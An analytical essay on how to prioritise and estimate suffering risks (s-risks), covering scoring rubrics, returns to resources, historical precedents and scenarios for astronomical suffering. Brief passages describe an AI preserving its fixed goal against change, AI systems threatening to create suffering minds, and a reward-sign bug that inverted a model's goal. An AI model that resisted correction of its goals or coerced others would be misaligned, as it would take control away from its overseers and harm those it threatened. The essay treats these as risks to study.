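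Scale also brings the value judgements behind the units of harm into the formula. 80,000 Hours measures scale mainly by the effects on future generations, but invites people with other values to use another definition.

### Adding up scores

Scale, tractability and neglectedness vary so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the sum of the three scores represents the good done per extra unit of resources.

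| Score | Scale: reduction in extinction risk if solved | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Tractability: share solved by doubling direct effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
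| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Among the rubric's other measures of scale is years of healthy life, where a score of 12 corresponds to saving 100 million a year, and the example given is curing cancer. 80,000 Hours calls the exchange rates between measures extremely uncertain. The rubric has no column for suffering risks, so anyone scoring them has to decide how much astronomical suffering is as bad as a given chance of extinction.

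Here are two invented problems:

| | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger problem | 16 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Smaller problem | 12 | 10 | 4 | 26 |

The smaller problem scores four points higher, so an extra unit of work on it does 100 times as much good. Solving it would do only a hundredth as much good as solving the larger one, but it receives a thousandth of the resources, and doubling its resources would solve ten times as large a share of it as doubling the larger problem's resources would solve of that problem.

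The rubric gives the same result in dollars. Another $1 billion a year would solve 0.1 per cent of the larger problem and so reduce extinction risk by 0.01 per cent, or 0.00001 per cent per million dollars. Another $1 million a year would solve 1 per cent of the smaller problem and reduce extinction risk by 0.001 per cent.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a lead of four points or more and regards a lead of three or less as a close call. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how accurate the scores are. If each score is typically off by one point, roughly a factor of three, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the gap between two totals is typically off by about 2.4 points, so a four-point lead is probably real. If each score is typically off by two points, a factor of ten, the gap is typically off by about 4.9 points, and a problem that leads by four points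 has roughly a one in five chance of being the less promising one. Scores for a catastrophe that has never happened seem likely to be off by at least a factor of ten.

By these scores, one problem is sometimes 10,000 times as promising as another, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the difference is that large. An extreme score may be a mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant may turn out to be useful in unexpected ways.

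### Why neglectedness matters

An extra dollar is a larger proportional increase for a problem that receives little money, but this matters only if a given proportional increase achieves about as much on neglected problems as on well-funded ones. The usual reason for expecting diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first, though this doesn't explain how fast returns fall. For example, mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already fund it, so 80,000 Hours considers it less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

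Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, part of a 2014 series for the Future of Humanity Institute, covers one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty we can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30 per cent chance of containing the true difficulty.

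He assumes that each problem has a threshold, D. Once people have spent D units of resources, they have solved it completely, and before that they have achieved nothing. Since we don't know D, he spreads the probability evenly over the plausible orders of magnitude. D is then as likely to be between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total resources reach R is:

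ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling R always adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to this chance, whatever R was before. The expected benefit therefore grows with log R. Differentiating with respect to R gives the chance that the next unit solves the problem:

1 / (R × ln(y/x))

The marginal value of resources is therefore proportional to 1/R, and a problem that has received a hundredth of the resources offers a hundred times as much per extra unit, if everything else is equal. (Measuring tractability by a full doubling makes the marginal value about 30 per cent too low, because the first units in a doubling do more than the last. The error is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns, so it doesn't affect comparisons.)

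Suppose a problem could take anywhere from one year of work to about a million years. That range contains twenty doublings, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. Under the formula, one more year of work has about a 0.7 per cent chance of success after 10 years and about a 0.007 per cent chance after 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt then allows for what we learn from failure. If people have spent R units without success, the difficulty must be greater than R, and the chance that the next unit succeeds becomes 1 / (R × ln(y/R)). In the example, the chances rise to about 0.9 per cent for the problem with 10 years of work behind it and 0.014 per cent for the one with 1,000, so an extra year on the more neglected problem is about 60 times as promising, instead of 100. He compares this with a Pareto distribution, a common model for quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude, and again finds that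 the chance is proportional to 1/R.

Some problems turn out to be impossible, so failure is also evidence that a problem has no solution. If we start with a 50 per cent chance that the problem is impossible, each doubling in the example has only a 2.5 per cent chance of success at first. After about 1,000 years of failed work, the probability that it is impossible has risen to two thirds, and the next doubling has about a 3 per cent chance of success. If we had known the problem was solvable, that chance would have been 10 per cent.

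### From single problems to whole fields

A single problem with a threshold has logarithmic returns only in expectation, since the actual result is all or nothing. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field with many different problems tends to have roughly logarithmic returns in practice. In a companion piece on the theory, he assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread somewhat smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Researchers solve the easy and valuable problems first, and then need more and more resources for each further step.

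If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be linear over time. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher counted first-rate scientific discoveries and found this pattern. US approvals of new drugs have also been roughly linear despite exponentially growing resources, though Cotton-Barratt notes that it is unclear whether running out of easy opportunities fully explains this.

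He expects the pattern to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. In research he cites, Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. If returns follow a square root, an extra unit of resources achieves ten times as much in a field with a hundredth of the resources, rather than the hundred times implied by logarithmic returns. The number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress, but the result is a reason not to assume that a very small field has the full hundredfold advantage.

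Other people will probably keep working on the problem, so its neglectedness also depends on future work. In Cotton-Barratt's account, solvable research problems are likely to be solved eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. For a catastrophe with a deadline, the outcome depends on how much work people will have done by then. If they have done 100 years of work so far and will do another 9,900 before the deadline, an extra year now adds 1% to the work done so far but only about 0.01% to the eventual total. A problem can therefore be very neglected today but much less neglected over the whole period before the deadline. Early work may still be worth more than its share of the total if it improves later work.

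### Thresholds and increasing returns

Logarithmic returns are a poor assumption when we know something about the spending threshold for solving a problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of COVID vaccines. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, while an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had one. The commenter concludes that logarithmic returns are essentially a starting assumption for someone who doesn't know the problem's structure.

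Cotton-Barratt recognises similar exceptions. A task might combine a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work, so the first 999 units can't complete it. Or there might be a slow, reliable method that takes 100,000 units, so the probability of success jumps at that point.

Returns can also be roughly constant. The post's example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where paying people to haul away each load costs about the same. Neglectedness is then irrelevant until the pile is gone.

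80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems, and that increasing returns are more likely within organisations. It says returns might increase at very small scales, but is unsure because the first people to work on a problem also find out whether it is worth pursuing. This is a fair defence of early research, but it is less persuasive for a project like an international ban, which may achieve nothing until nearly every country has joined.

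### Neglected for good reasons

A problem may receive few resources because people have examined it and concluded that they can do little about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few research institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think this would be very hard. A low tractability score should reflect that difficulty, but someone who knows little about a field may give a problem an average score for tractability and a high one for neglectedness. Other people's pessimism would then raise the problem's priority.

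Some areas may have no organisations for donors to fund. A commenter on the tractability post studied adaptation to extreme heat and rejected it as an area for donations after finding no organisation that worked on it. The commenter thought that funding might lead to such organisations over time, but doubted that the returns would be logarithmic.

Problems can also be neglected for bad reasons, such as indifference to the victims. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about a group X times as much as the average person should expect to have X times as much impact, by their own standards, from helping it. People who care about animals, future generations or digital minds therefore have a reason to expect that others have left good opportunities. The argument works only to the extent that other people's values explain the neglect. If others stayed away because they didn't know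 how to help, caring more doesn't make the problem easier.

A problem can also look more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort from indirect effort, such as biomedical research with other aims, which it thinks probably accounts for most progress on preventing ageing. It usually counts only direct effort and adjusts its estimate of tractability to compensate. The adjustment can be large. If 10 people work on a problem directly and indirect effort contributes as much as 990 more people would, doubling the direct effort increases the total by only 1 per cent. With logarithmic returns, that solves about a seventieth as much of the problem as doubling all the effort would.

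A problem with no resources would have infinite neglectedness. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

### How much tractability varies

The rubric allows tractability to vary by a factor of 10,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the real range is usually much narrower. Its baseline is a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the current resources, for the same chance. The author thinks that such an increase would give humanity a much better chance than 10 per cent, even on very hard problems such as starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times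 more tractable than the baseline would be almost completely solved by one doubling, and important, neglected problems that easy are rare. Most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

If that is right, low tractability usually can't cancel a very large advantage in scale and neglectedness. The post gives a hypothetical example in which someone agrees that one cause is 300 times larger than another but suggests that the larger one might be 100 times less tractable. Such a strong claim needs evidence specific to those causes.

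The argument depends on three assumptions: that returns are logarithmic, that the problem is solvable in theory, and that there is some plan of attack. To illustrate the third, the post quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no plan of attack. All three assumptions can be disputed for suffering risks, so using the hundredfold range as evidence that these risks are tractable would assume much of what needs to be proved.

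Work on a problem can also make it worse. One commenter points out that we know so little about wild animal welfare that it is hard to tell whether a given intervention helps or harms on balance. The share of the problem solved might then be zero or negative, and a logarithmic score cannot represent either. Even the lowest tractability score, 0, stands for a positive effect, so anyone using the scores must first judge that the work does more good than harm in expectation.

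### Drawing the boundaries

How we define a problem can change its score. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. This helps someone choosing between diseases, but comparing malaria with the whole of education would be misleading.

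The opposite mistake is to define the problem broadly when scoring scale and narrowly when scoring neglectedness. Someone might count all possible astronomical suffering towards the scale of s-risks, but count only people who describe their work as s-risk research when scoring neglectedness. If the relevant effort were really 100 times larger than the effort counted, the total score would be four points too high, which is as large as the gap between the two invented problems above.

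Broad definitions can also make a problem look too promising if we assume that tractability varies by at most a factor of a hundred. If we expand a problem to include related problems that would be a thousand times as valuable to solve, but that nobody can influence today, its scale rises by six points and its neglectedness barely changes. The share of the problem that current work can solve falls by a factor of a thousand, so tractability should also fall by six points. Under the assumption, we subtract only four. The expanded problem then looks ten times as promising as the original, though people would do exactly the same work.

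This error is especially easy to make with suffering risks, because they include events that might happen millions of years from now in other galaxies. One remedy is to count only the part of the problem that people can plausibly affect. Another is to keep the broad definition and lower the estimate of tractability to fully account for the part they can't.

### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

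We can sometimes compare options without the formula. If a treatment costs $100 per person and saves one life for every 50 people treated, it costs $5,000 to save a life. A donor can compare that with other treatments without knowing how many people the disease kills or how much others spend on it. 80,000 Hours agrees that this approach is sensible when cost data and a common measure of outcomes are available.

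A direct estimate of what the next dollar would achieve also prevents people from giving neglectedness too much weight. Heavy existing funding suggests that the best opportunities may be gone, but the estimate already accounts for this, so marking the problem down again for its funding would count it twice. A crowded field may still have excellent projects, and a particular person may be unusually good at them. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, which could outweigh a difference of two to four points in neglectedness.

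The main defence of the formula is that cost-effectiveness often can't be estimated directly. 80,000 Hours gives political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions as examples. Much of the work on s-risks has the same problem, because nobody can count the astronomical catastrophes that past projects prevented. But splitting the question into scale, tractability and neglectedness doesn't provide the missing evidence, and a guess at tractability may just be a guess at cost-effectiveness in another form.

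Checking a score against a specific project is still worthwhile. If the scores imply that three researchers could eliminate a thousandth of all s-risk in two years, we can ask what they would have to discover and who would have to act on it. If nobody can give a plausible answer, the tractability score is probably too high.

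## What historical precedents and known mechanisms say about probability

Nobody can calculate the probability of s-risks from past frequencies, because there are no known cases. But mass suffering has happened on a smaller scale, and its causes are fairly well understood. If the same causes could operate in a much larger civilisation, astronomical suffering is more than a logical possibility.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) divides s-risks into three types according to how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when someone pursues another goal and an efficient way of reaching it causes a lot of suffering as a side effect. Agential s-risks come from someone who intends to cause harm. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, calls his examples informed guesses. He thinks they might account for only a small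 fraction of s-risks, because future ones may be as hard to foresee as the atomic bomb was for scholars in the Middle Ages.

### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is the usual precedent for incidental s-risks. Farmers crowd chickens into sheds because it is the cheapest way to produce meat and eggs, not because they want the chickens to suffer.

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts the number of land animals slaughtered for food in 2024 at 87.9 billion. That figure excludes fish because the FAO records them by weight. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, therefore estimated the number of farmed fish killed from their total tonnage and the estimated weight of one fish at slaughter. Fishcount has extended these estimates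 to 2022 and also covers crustaceans. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, used a similar method for wild fish.

| Animals killed per year | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals (2024) | 88 billion | – |
| Farmed fish (2022) | 133 billion | 86–181 billion |
| Farmed crustaceans (2022) | 630 billion | 310–950 billion |
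| Wild-caught fish (average for 2000–2019) | – | 1.1–2.2 trillion |

Farmed animals total about 850 billion a year, but nearly three quarters are crustaceans. Someone who doubts that crustaceans can suffer would count about 220 billion.

The number of deaths is a poor measure of suffering, which depends on how the animals live. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74 per cent of farmed land animals live in factory farms, or 94 per cent of all livestock if farmed fish are included. Both figures are very uncertain. Even the better American data are based on how long a farm confines its animals and how many it holds, not on how much space each animal has. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) notes that farmers castrate many animals without anaesthetic and often cut chickens' beaks to stop them from fighting.

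Some of this suffering costs little to prevent. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes a campaign that persuaded hundreds of American and European companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The change added 1 to 3 cents to the cost of an egg, and 80,000 Hours credits it with sparing about a billion chickens from cages. The companies could have afforded the change earlier, but they made it only after campaigners pressed them.

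The Atlantic slave trade is an older precedent. The SlaveVoyages database (2008) estimates that 12.5 million captives left Africa and 10.7 million landed, so roughly one in seven did not complete the journey. Just over two centuries ago, Europeans who thought about the trade saw no moral difference between shipping people and shipping wheat or sugar.

DiGiovanni treats slavery mainly as incidental harm, because slaveholders wanted labour and gave their victims little moral consideration. He makes an exception for corporal punishment, but it is a large one. Slaveholders used punishment to make people work, so slavery combined incidental and deliberate harm, and indifference to the victims made deliberate cruelty profitable.

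Factory farming and slavery are good evidence that an economy can cause enormous suffering without anyone valuing the suffering itself. It is enough that the victims have no power and those who benefit won't pay for an alternative. But neither precedent is close to an s-risk in size. Baumann says animal farming does not qualify as one, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. If "several" means three, matching that scale through animal farming would take a thousand planets, each with as many farmed animals as Earth.

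### Deliberate harm

For agential s-risks, the main precedents are wars and cruel rulers. 80,000 Hours estimates that wars and political famines killed an average of two million people a year in the twentieth century. Recent tolls are lower but rising. The Peace Research Institute Oslo puts deaths in battle-related violence at 245,000 in 2025, up from 188,000 in 2024, and counts 65 conflicts involving states, the most since records began in 1946. One-sided violence, in which governments or armed groups deliberately kill civilians, caused about 76,500 deaths in 2025, according to Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) figures in Gunnarsson (2026). That is more than five times as many as the year before and the most since 1994.

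Most people who start wars want territory, security or power, and much of the suffering they cause is a means to those ends or a side effect. Baumann's clearer examples of people wanting harm are sadism, hatred of another group and vengeance. Vengeance may be the most persistent of these. DiGiovanni notes that few people want to increase suffering indiscriminately, but many believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. Because this belief appears throughout history, he doubts that it is a fluke that will disappear by itself.

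Baumann names Hitler and Stalin as cases in which a leader's character contributed to great harm. In research DiGiovanni cites, Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tended to occur together. DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may also be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually eager for power. Even if sadists are rare in the population, they could then be more common among rulers. But no dictator has ruled the whole Earth. Dictators have also depended on officials and soldiers who could refuse orders, and have eventually died or lost power. A ruler would have to escape most of these limits to cause an s-risk.

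People also harm victims to put pressure on others who care about them, as besiegers and hostage-takers do. The suffering is useful to the attacker even if nobody involved enjoys it.

Factory farming has far more victims than deliberate harm. The number of land animals farmers slaughter in a year is more than 400 times the number of people killed by wars and political famines in the twentieth century. How much that matters depends on how one weighs a chicken against a person, but most of the victims could remain even if nobody acted out of malice.

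### Suffering that no one causes

Wild animals are the precedent for natural s-risks. Baumann writes that they are the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth and that they suffer from hunger, injury, disease and predation. The fishing figures give a very low minimum for their number. If people catch more than a trillion wild fish in a year, at least that many were alive at some point that year, and caught fish are only some of all wild animals.

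Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other types, since nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering. DiGiovanni is less reassured, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and the apparent absence of intelligent aliens doesn't imply that there are no sentient ones. DiGiovanni seems right, because astronomers might notice a civilisation that had rebuilt its galaxy but couldn't detect animals comparable to fish.

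Life on Earth is evidence that evolution can produce widespread suffering once there are animals. But it is weak evidence of how often animals evolve, because Earth is only one planet and observers living on it were bound to find animals there.

People already have a few ways to help wild animals, such as vaccines and contraception, but rarely use them for that purpose. DiGiovanni suggests this neglect might continue in space because future people might not care, might prefer other goals such as leaving nature alone, or might fear making things worse. Better forecasting could remove that fear, but it wouldn't change people's goals.

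### What would have to be added

New technology can greatly increase the harm from these familiar causes. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites trains, mechanised weapons and nuclear fission, which let twentieth-century armies do harm that earlier generations could not have imagined. Four developments singled out in the literature could turn the precedents into s-risks.

Space settlement would provide far more energy, material and room than Earth has. 80,000 Hours thinks people will probably settle space in some sense if humanity survives and technology continues to advance.

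Digital minds could far outnumber animals, because making another might only require copying and running a file. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, says that several popular theories of consciousness allow for artificial sentience in principle. He also describes a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. If the brain is no longer sentient at the end, it is hard to say at which chip it stopped. But whether digital minds would be sentient is still an open question. Under integrated information theory, one of the theories on Baumann's list, consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure, so an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a brain might feel nothing.

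Powerful AI could carry out projects too large for human labour, since people can copy an AI system much faster than they can train workers. It could also make lock-in more likely. A system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, because it judges the proposed change by its current goal.

Lock-in would make the suffering last. Slaving voyages crossed the Atlantic from the early sixteenth century until the 1860s, but eventually enough people turned against them. An s-risk might be permanent if those in power could prevent such a change of opinion, or if civilisations had spread too far apart to coordinate. But a catastrophe with enough victims could be astronomical without lasting for ever.

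Some scenarios need only one or two of these developments. Baumann points out, for example, that people could spread wild animals to other planets without artificial sentience or advanced AI. Other scenarios may need all four. If each development has a 50 per cent chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. These conditional chances could be much higher than the chance of each development considered separately, because powerful AI would make the other three easier.

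Even with all four in place, someone would still have to cause the suffering or allow it. The precedents are useful for judging that last step, because they suggest that people with power over voiceless beings often treat them terribly. They are almost no help in estimating whether computers can be conscious or whether anyone will settle other stars.

### Digital minds and simulations

Unnoticed suffering in digital minds would resemble factory farming. Suppose a civilisation needs vast amounts of computation, uses programs that learn from rewards and penalties, and copies the best ones billions of times. Animals evolved to feel pain, which helps them learn what to avoid, so Baumann suggests that learning may be more efficient with both negative and positive signals. If some of the programs are complex enough to be conscious, the penalties might hurt. The programs may have no legal protection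 and no way to complain, and their owners may not know or care that anything is wrong.

The weakest step in the argument is from penalties to pain. In machine learning, a penalty is a number that training uses to change a program's behaviour, and nobody knows whether such a process could feel like anything. Designers might also be able to build capable minds that don't suffer. DiGiovanni thinks this s-risk is unlikely by default if building such minds is very easy, but that some agents may not make the effort if it is hard. Companies kept hens in cages to save a few cents an egg, which suggests that it would have to be very easy for the risk to be unlikely.

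Research could also cause suffering. Scientists already harm animals in experiments, and some have experimented on people without their consent. A future civilisation might simulate others to predict how they would act in a conflict. More detail would make the forecasts better, and at some level of detail the simulated individuals would become conscious. Bostrom calls such harm "mindcrime". DiGiovanni describes simulations of how life evolves on other planets, which might contain many generations of suffering animals. Removing the suffering would take effort and make the simulation less accurate, so the operators might leave it in. Baumann adds that some might run cruel simulations for entertainment, as the Romans watched gladiators.

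This mechanism depends on whether such detail is useful enough to justify the computing power it requires. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule of air, and a civilisation might predict its rivals well enough with models too coarse to contain sentient beings. But a civilisation with astronomical computing power could create astronomical suffering with a small fraction of it, so a preference for coarse models would be weak protection unless nearly everyone shared it.

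### Conflict between powerful agents

A powerful agent could also cause suffering deliberately without valuing it. Suppose two AI systems control large regions of space, and one of them cares about sentient beings. The other demands some of its territory and threatens to create enormous numbers of suffering minds if it refuses. If the threat works, it takes almost no resources. But the first system might refuse because it suspects a bluff or has a policy of never giving in. The second might then carry out the threat to make its future threats credible, even though both systems would have done better with a deal.

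That gives both of them a reason to avoid such an outcome, as DiGiovanni acknowledges. Human states have the same reason to avoid war but often fail. Two well-known explanations are that each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength and that neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. DiGiovanni expects these problems to affect advanced AI systems too, to the extent that they behave as rational players in game theory. They might have better ways than governments do to verify claims and commit to promises. This would help them reach agreements, but being able to commit to promises may also let them commit to threats.

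Wider moral concern is less of a safeguard against threats to cause suffering than it is in the other cases, because such threats only work on someone who cares about that suffering.

Some AI systems might come to want others to suffer. DiGiovanni argues that training could favour spite or vengefulness, much as evolution seems to have favoured them in humans, or that a system trained on human text could imitate them. His example of imitation is the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in 2023. It only produced hostile messages, which are weak evidence of what a system would do if it controlled a great deal of resources.

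### Near misses

In a near miss, designers almost succeed in giving an AI system the right values, but a small error makes it pursue something terrible. DiGiovanni starts by observing that most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. A system whose only goal is to produce as much steel as possible would create suffering minds if they helped it make steel, but would otherwise have no reason to. But a system meant to reduce suffering has to recognise suffering and choose its actions by how much they cause. If an error reverses the goal, the system can use the same abilities to create as much suffering as possible.

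In 2019, OpenAI researchers described a harmless version of this problem, which DiGiovanni cites. They were training a language model on people's ratings of its outputs, and a bug made it learn to produce as many badly rated outputs as possible instead of as few. This kind of training gives each output a score and adjusts the model to raise the score, so one misplaced minus sign is enough to train the model to produce the worst outputs.

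The case is good evidence that an ordinary programming mistake can reverse a goal in practice, but much weaker evidence that the mistake would remain in a system with power over anything important. Designers can easily recognise a model that does the exact opposite of what they want once they look at its behaviour. For a complete reversal to cause an s-risk, they would have to skip that check or be unable to stop the system afterwards.

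A subtler error might be harder to catch. DiGiovanni mentions a system that cares about sentient minds but has a flawed idea of happiness. It might fill a galaxy with minds it considers happy but that are in agony, and testers who shared its idea of happiness would find nothing wrong.

A near miss can happen only if designers partly succeed, because a system's goals probably won't involve suffering at all if they fail badly, and will include preventing it if they succeed completely. Nobody knows how wide the range between those outcomes is, or how much of it contains errors that make suffering a goal rather than something the system handles poorly.

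### The case for a low probability

Hardly anyone wants a universe full of suffering. 80,000 Hours observes that agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering, and that there may be strong incentives to prevent s-risks. DiGiovanni likewise lists the incentives of most intelligent agents among the reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable. Creating suffering would also use resources that a civilisation could put to other purposes. These are strong reasons to doubt scenarios in which someone values suffering for its own sake. They are weaker reasons to doubt scenarios in which suffering is a side effect, since factory farming grew to its present size although almost nobody wanted animals to suffer.

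Another reason DiGiovanni gives is the lack of direct evidence for s-risks. The lack of historical evidence means little, because until recently people had neither the technology nor the population to cause suffering on such a scale. It matters more that the mechanisms above are mostly untested. Each includes at least one step, such as a conscious simulation, that has no known example.

Concern for others has also widened over time. Europeans treated slaving as ordinary business for centuries, but the British navy later captured more than 1,200 slave ships while trying to suppress the trade. Britain had once led this profitable trade, so its campaign against it is among the best historical evidence that indifference can end. DiGiovanni also cites long-term improvements in human health and life satisfaction, and a tendency to give more kinds of beings moral consideration. If these trends continue,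 people might protect digital minds long before there are trillions of them.

The record is worse for beings that can't make demands. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Faunalytics finds that the number of land animals slaughtered grew by 1.85 per cent in 2024, about twice as fast as the human population. 80,000 Hours says that the number of vegetarians and vegans has barely changed over 20 years of animal advocacy, although campaigns against cages succeeded in that time.

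Progress for humans is incomplete as well. *50 million people in modern slavery* (UN News, 2022) reports that 28 million people were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages in 2021, and that both numbers had risen significantly in five years. So a practice can survive nearly universal condemnation. The figures don't show that abolition achieved nothing, because they cover more than the kind of slavery that existed in the Americas, and the world has many more people than in 1800.

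Technology may remove old causes of suffering even if people's values hardly change. Meat grown from cells could make animal farming obsolete. DiGiovanni describes a similar argument that digital minds would largely replace biological ones because they are cheaper to create and more productive, and that their designers could make them happy. Baumann considers the general version, that people care at least a little about suffering and avoiding it gets easier as technology improves, so there will be less of it. This is probably the best reason to be optimistic about incidental s-risks, because even slight concern is enough for people to choose an alternative that requires no sacrifice.

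Baumann replies that people tend to adopt the most economically efficient solution whether or not it involves suffering, as they did with factory farming. He adds that cheaper alternatives do not address escalating conflicts or malice. Population growth could also outweigh the improvement. If the share of beings with wretched lives fell from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent while the population grew a millionfold, the number of wretched lives would still increase a thousandfold.

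Finally, the futures in question are quite specific. For a workforce of suffering digital minds to arise and last, conscious software must be possible, the useful kinds must be prone to suffering, the alternatives must have some disadvantage, and those with the power to stop it must let it continue for a long time. If any of these conditions fails, that scenario doesn't happen. Writers on s-risks answer that many other scenarios might still occur, including ones nobody has thought of, but there may also be safeguards nobody has thought of. Unknown possibilities justify wide uncertainty, but it isn't obvious that they should raise the estimated probability.

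### Whether terrible futures need fewer conditions than good ones

DiGiovanni reports an opposing argument that a truly utopian future requires many desirable conditions at once, whereas a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that extreme, widespread suffering seems bad under many worldviews, but a flourishing future may require justice or beauty as well as happiness. A future might fall short of utopia only because it lacks justice, while enough torture would make any future terrible.

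If utopia requires ten independent conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance that all ten are met is about 11 per cent. This is a convincing argument that utopia is improbable, but the remaining 89 per cent includes extinction, stagnation, machines that feel nothing and many merely disappointing futures, as well as astronomical suffering. We can infer very little from utopia's improbability about how the remaining probability is divided among these outcomes.

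The argument also leaves out people's intentions. There are far more ways to arrange bricks as rubble than as a house, yet streets are full of houses because people set out to build them. Many people will try to bring about a good future and hardly anyone will try to bring about a terrible one, so the good one may be more likely even if it has to meet more conditions. How reassuring this is depends on whose good they have in mind. For example, people invented the battery cage to improve their own lives, and it causes hens to suffer.

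## What experts and surveys say about probability

There are no past s-risks to count, so any estimate of their probability has to rely on judgement. The writers who most directly address the question compare s-risks with extinction instead of giving numbers, and at first they seem to contradict each other.

### Comparisons with extinction

In his 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel argues that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, because they require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect, and because a superintelligent AI could cause suffering as a by-product. He adds that the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about existential risks from AI but not about s-risks.

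This is a good argument that s-risks are possible if AI extinction is possible, but a weak argument that they are nearly as likely. After taking over, the AI would have to create minds, those minds would have to be conscious, and they would have to suffer on a vast scale. If each of these three steps had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, a takeover would lead to an s-risk one time in eight. S-risks that don't need a takeover would add to the total, but Daniel doesn't estimate how likely either kind is.

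DiGiovanni wrote in 2023 that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. 80,000 Hours also considers outcomes worse than extinction much less likely than extinction, but adds that this is hard to know because so few people study s-risks.

| Source | Event | Compared with | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, Center on Long-Term Risk (2017) | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than all so far | Extinction through AI | Not much less likely |
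| DiGiovanni (2023) | The worst s-risks | Human extinction | Much less likely |
| 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than extinction | Human extinction | Much less likely |

The events in the second column are so different that one person could agree with every row. Here are some invented beliefs about the future:

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | 10% |
| Humanity survives but stays small | 40% |
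| A vast, mostly happy civilisation with far more severe suffering than Earth has seen | 47% |
| A vast civilisation with more suffering than happiness | 2.9% |
| A vast civilisation where nearly everyone is in agony | 0.1% |

If an s-risk is any future with far more suffering than there has been so far, this person gives it a probability of 50 per cent, five times that of extinction. If it must also be worse than extinction, and happiness can make up for suffering, the figure is 3 per cent. For the worst s-risks alone, it is 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of the probability of extinction. Someone with the same expectations about the future who thinks no happiness can compensate for severe suffering would put the probability of a future worse than extinction at 50 per cent, so defining s-risks as worse than extinction doesn't remove the value judgement from the estimate.

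The third column also matters because, if AI accounted for only a tenth of all extinction risk, s-risks could be as likely as extinction through AI but only a tenth as likely as extinction from all causes. Daniel also switches between extinction and existential risk when stating his claim, and by his own account existential risk includes most s-risks. The written version of his talk opens with a different definition of s-risks, the one relative to expected future suffering.

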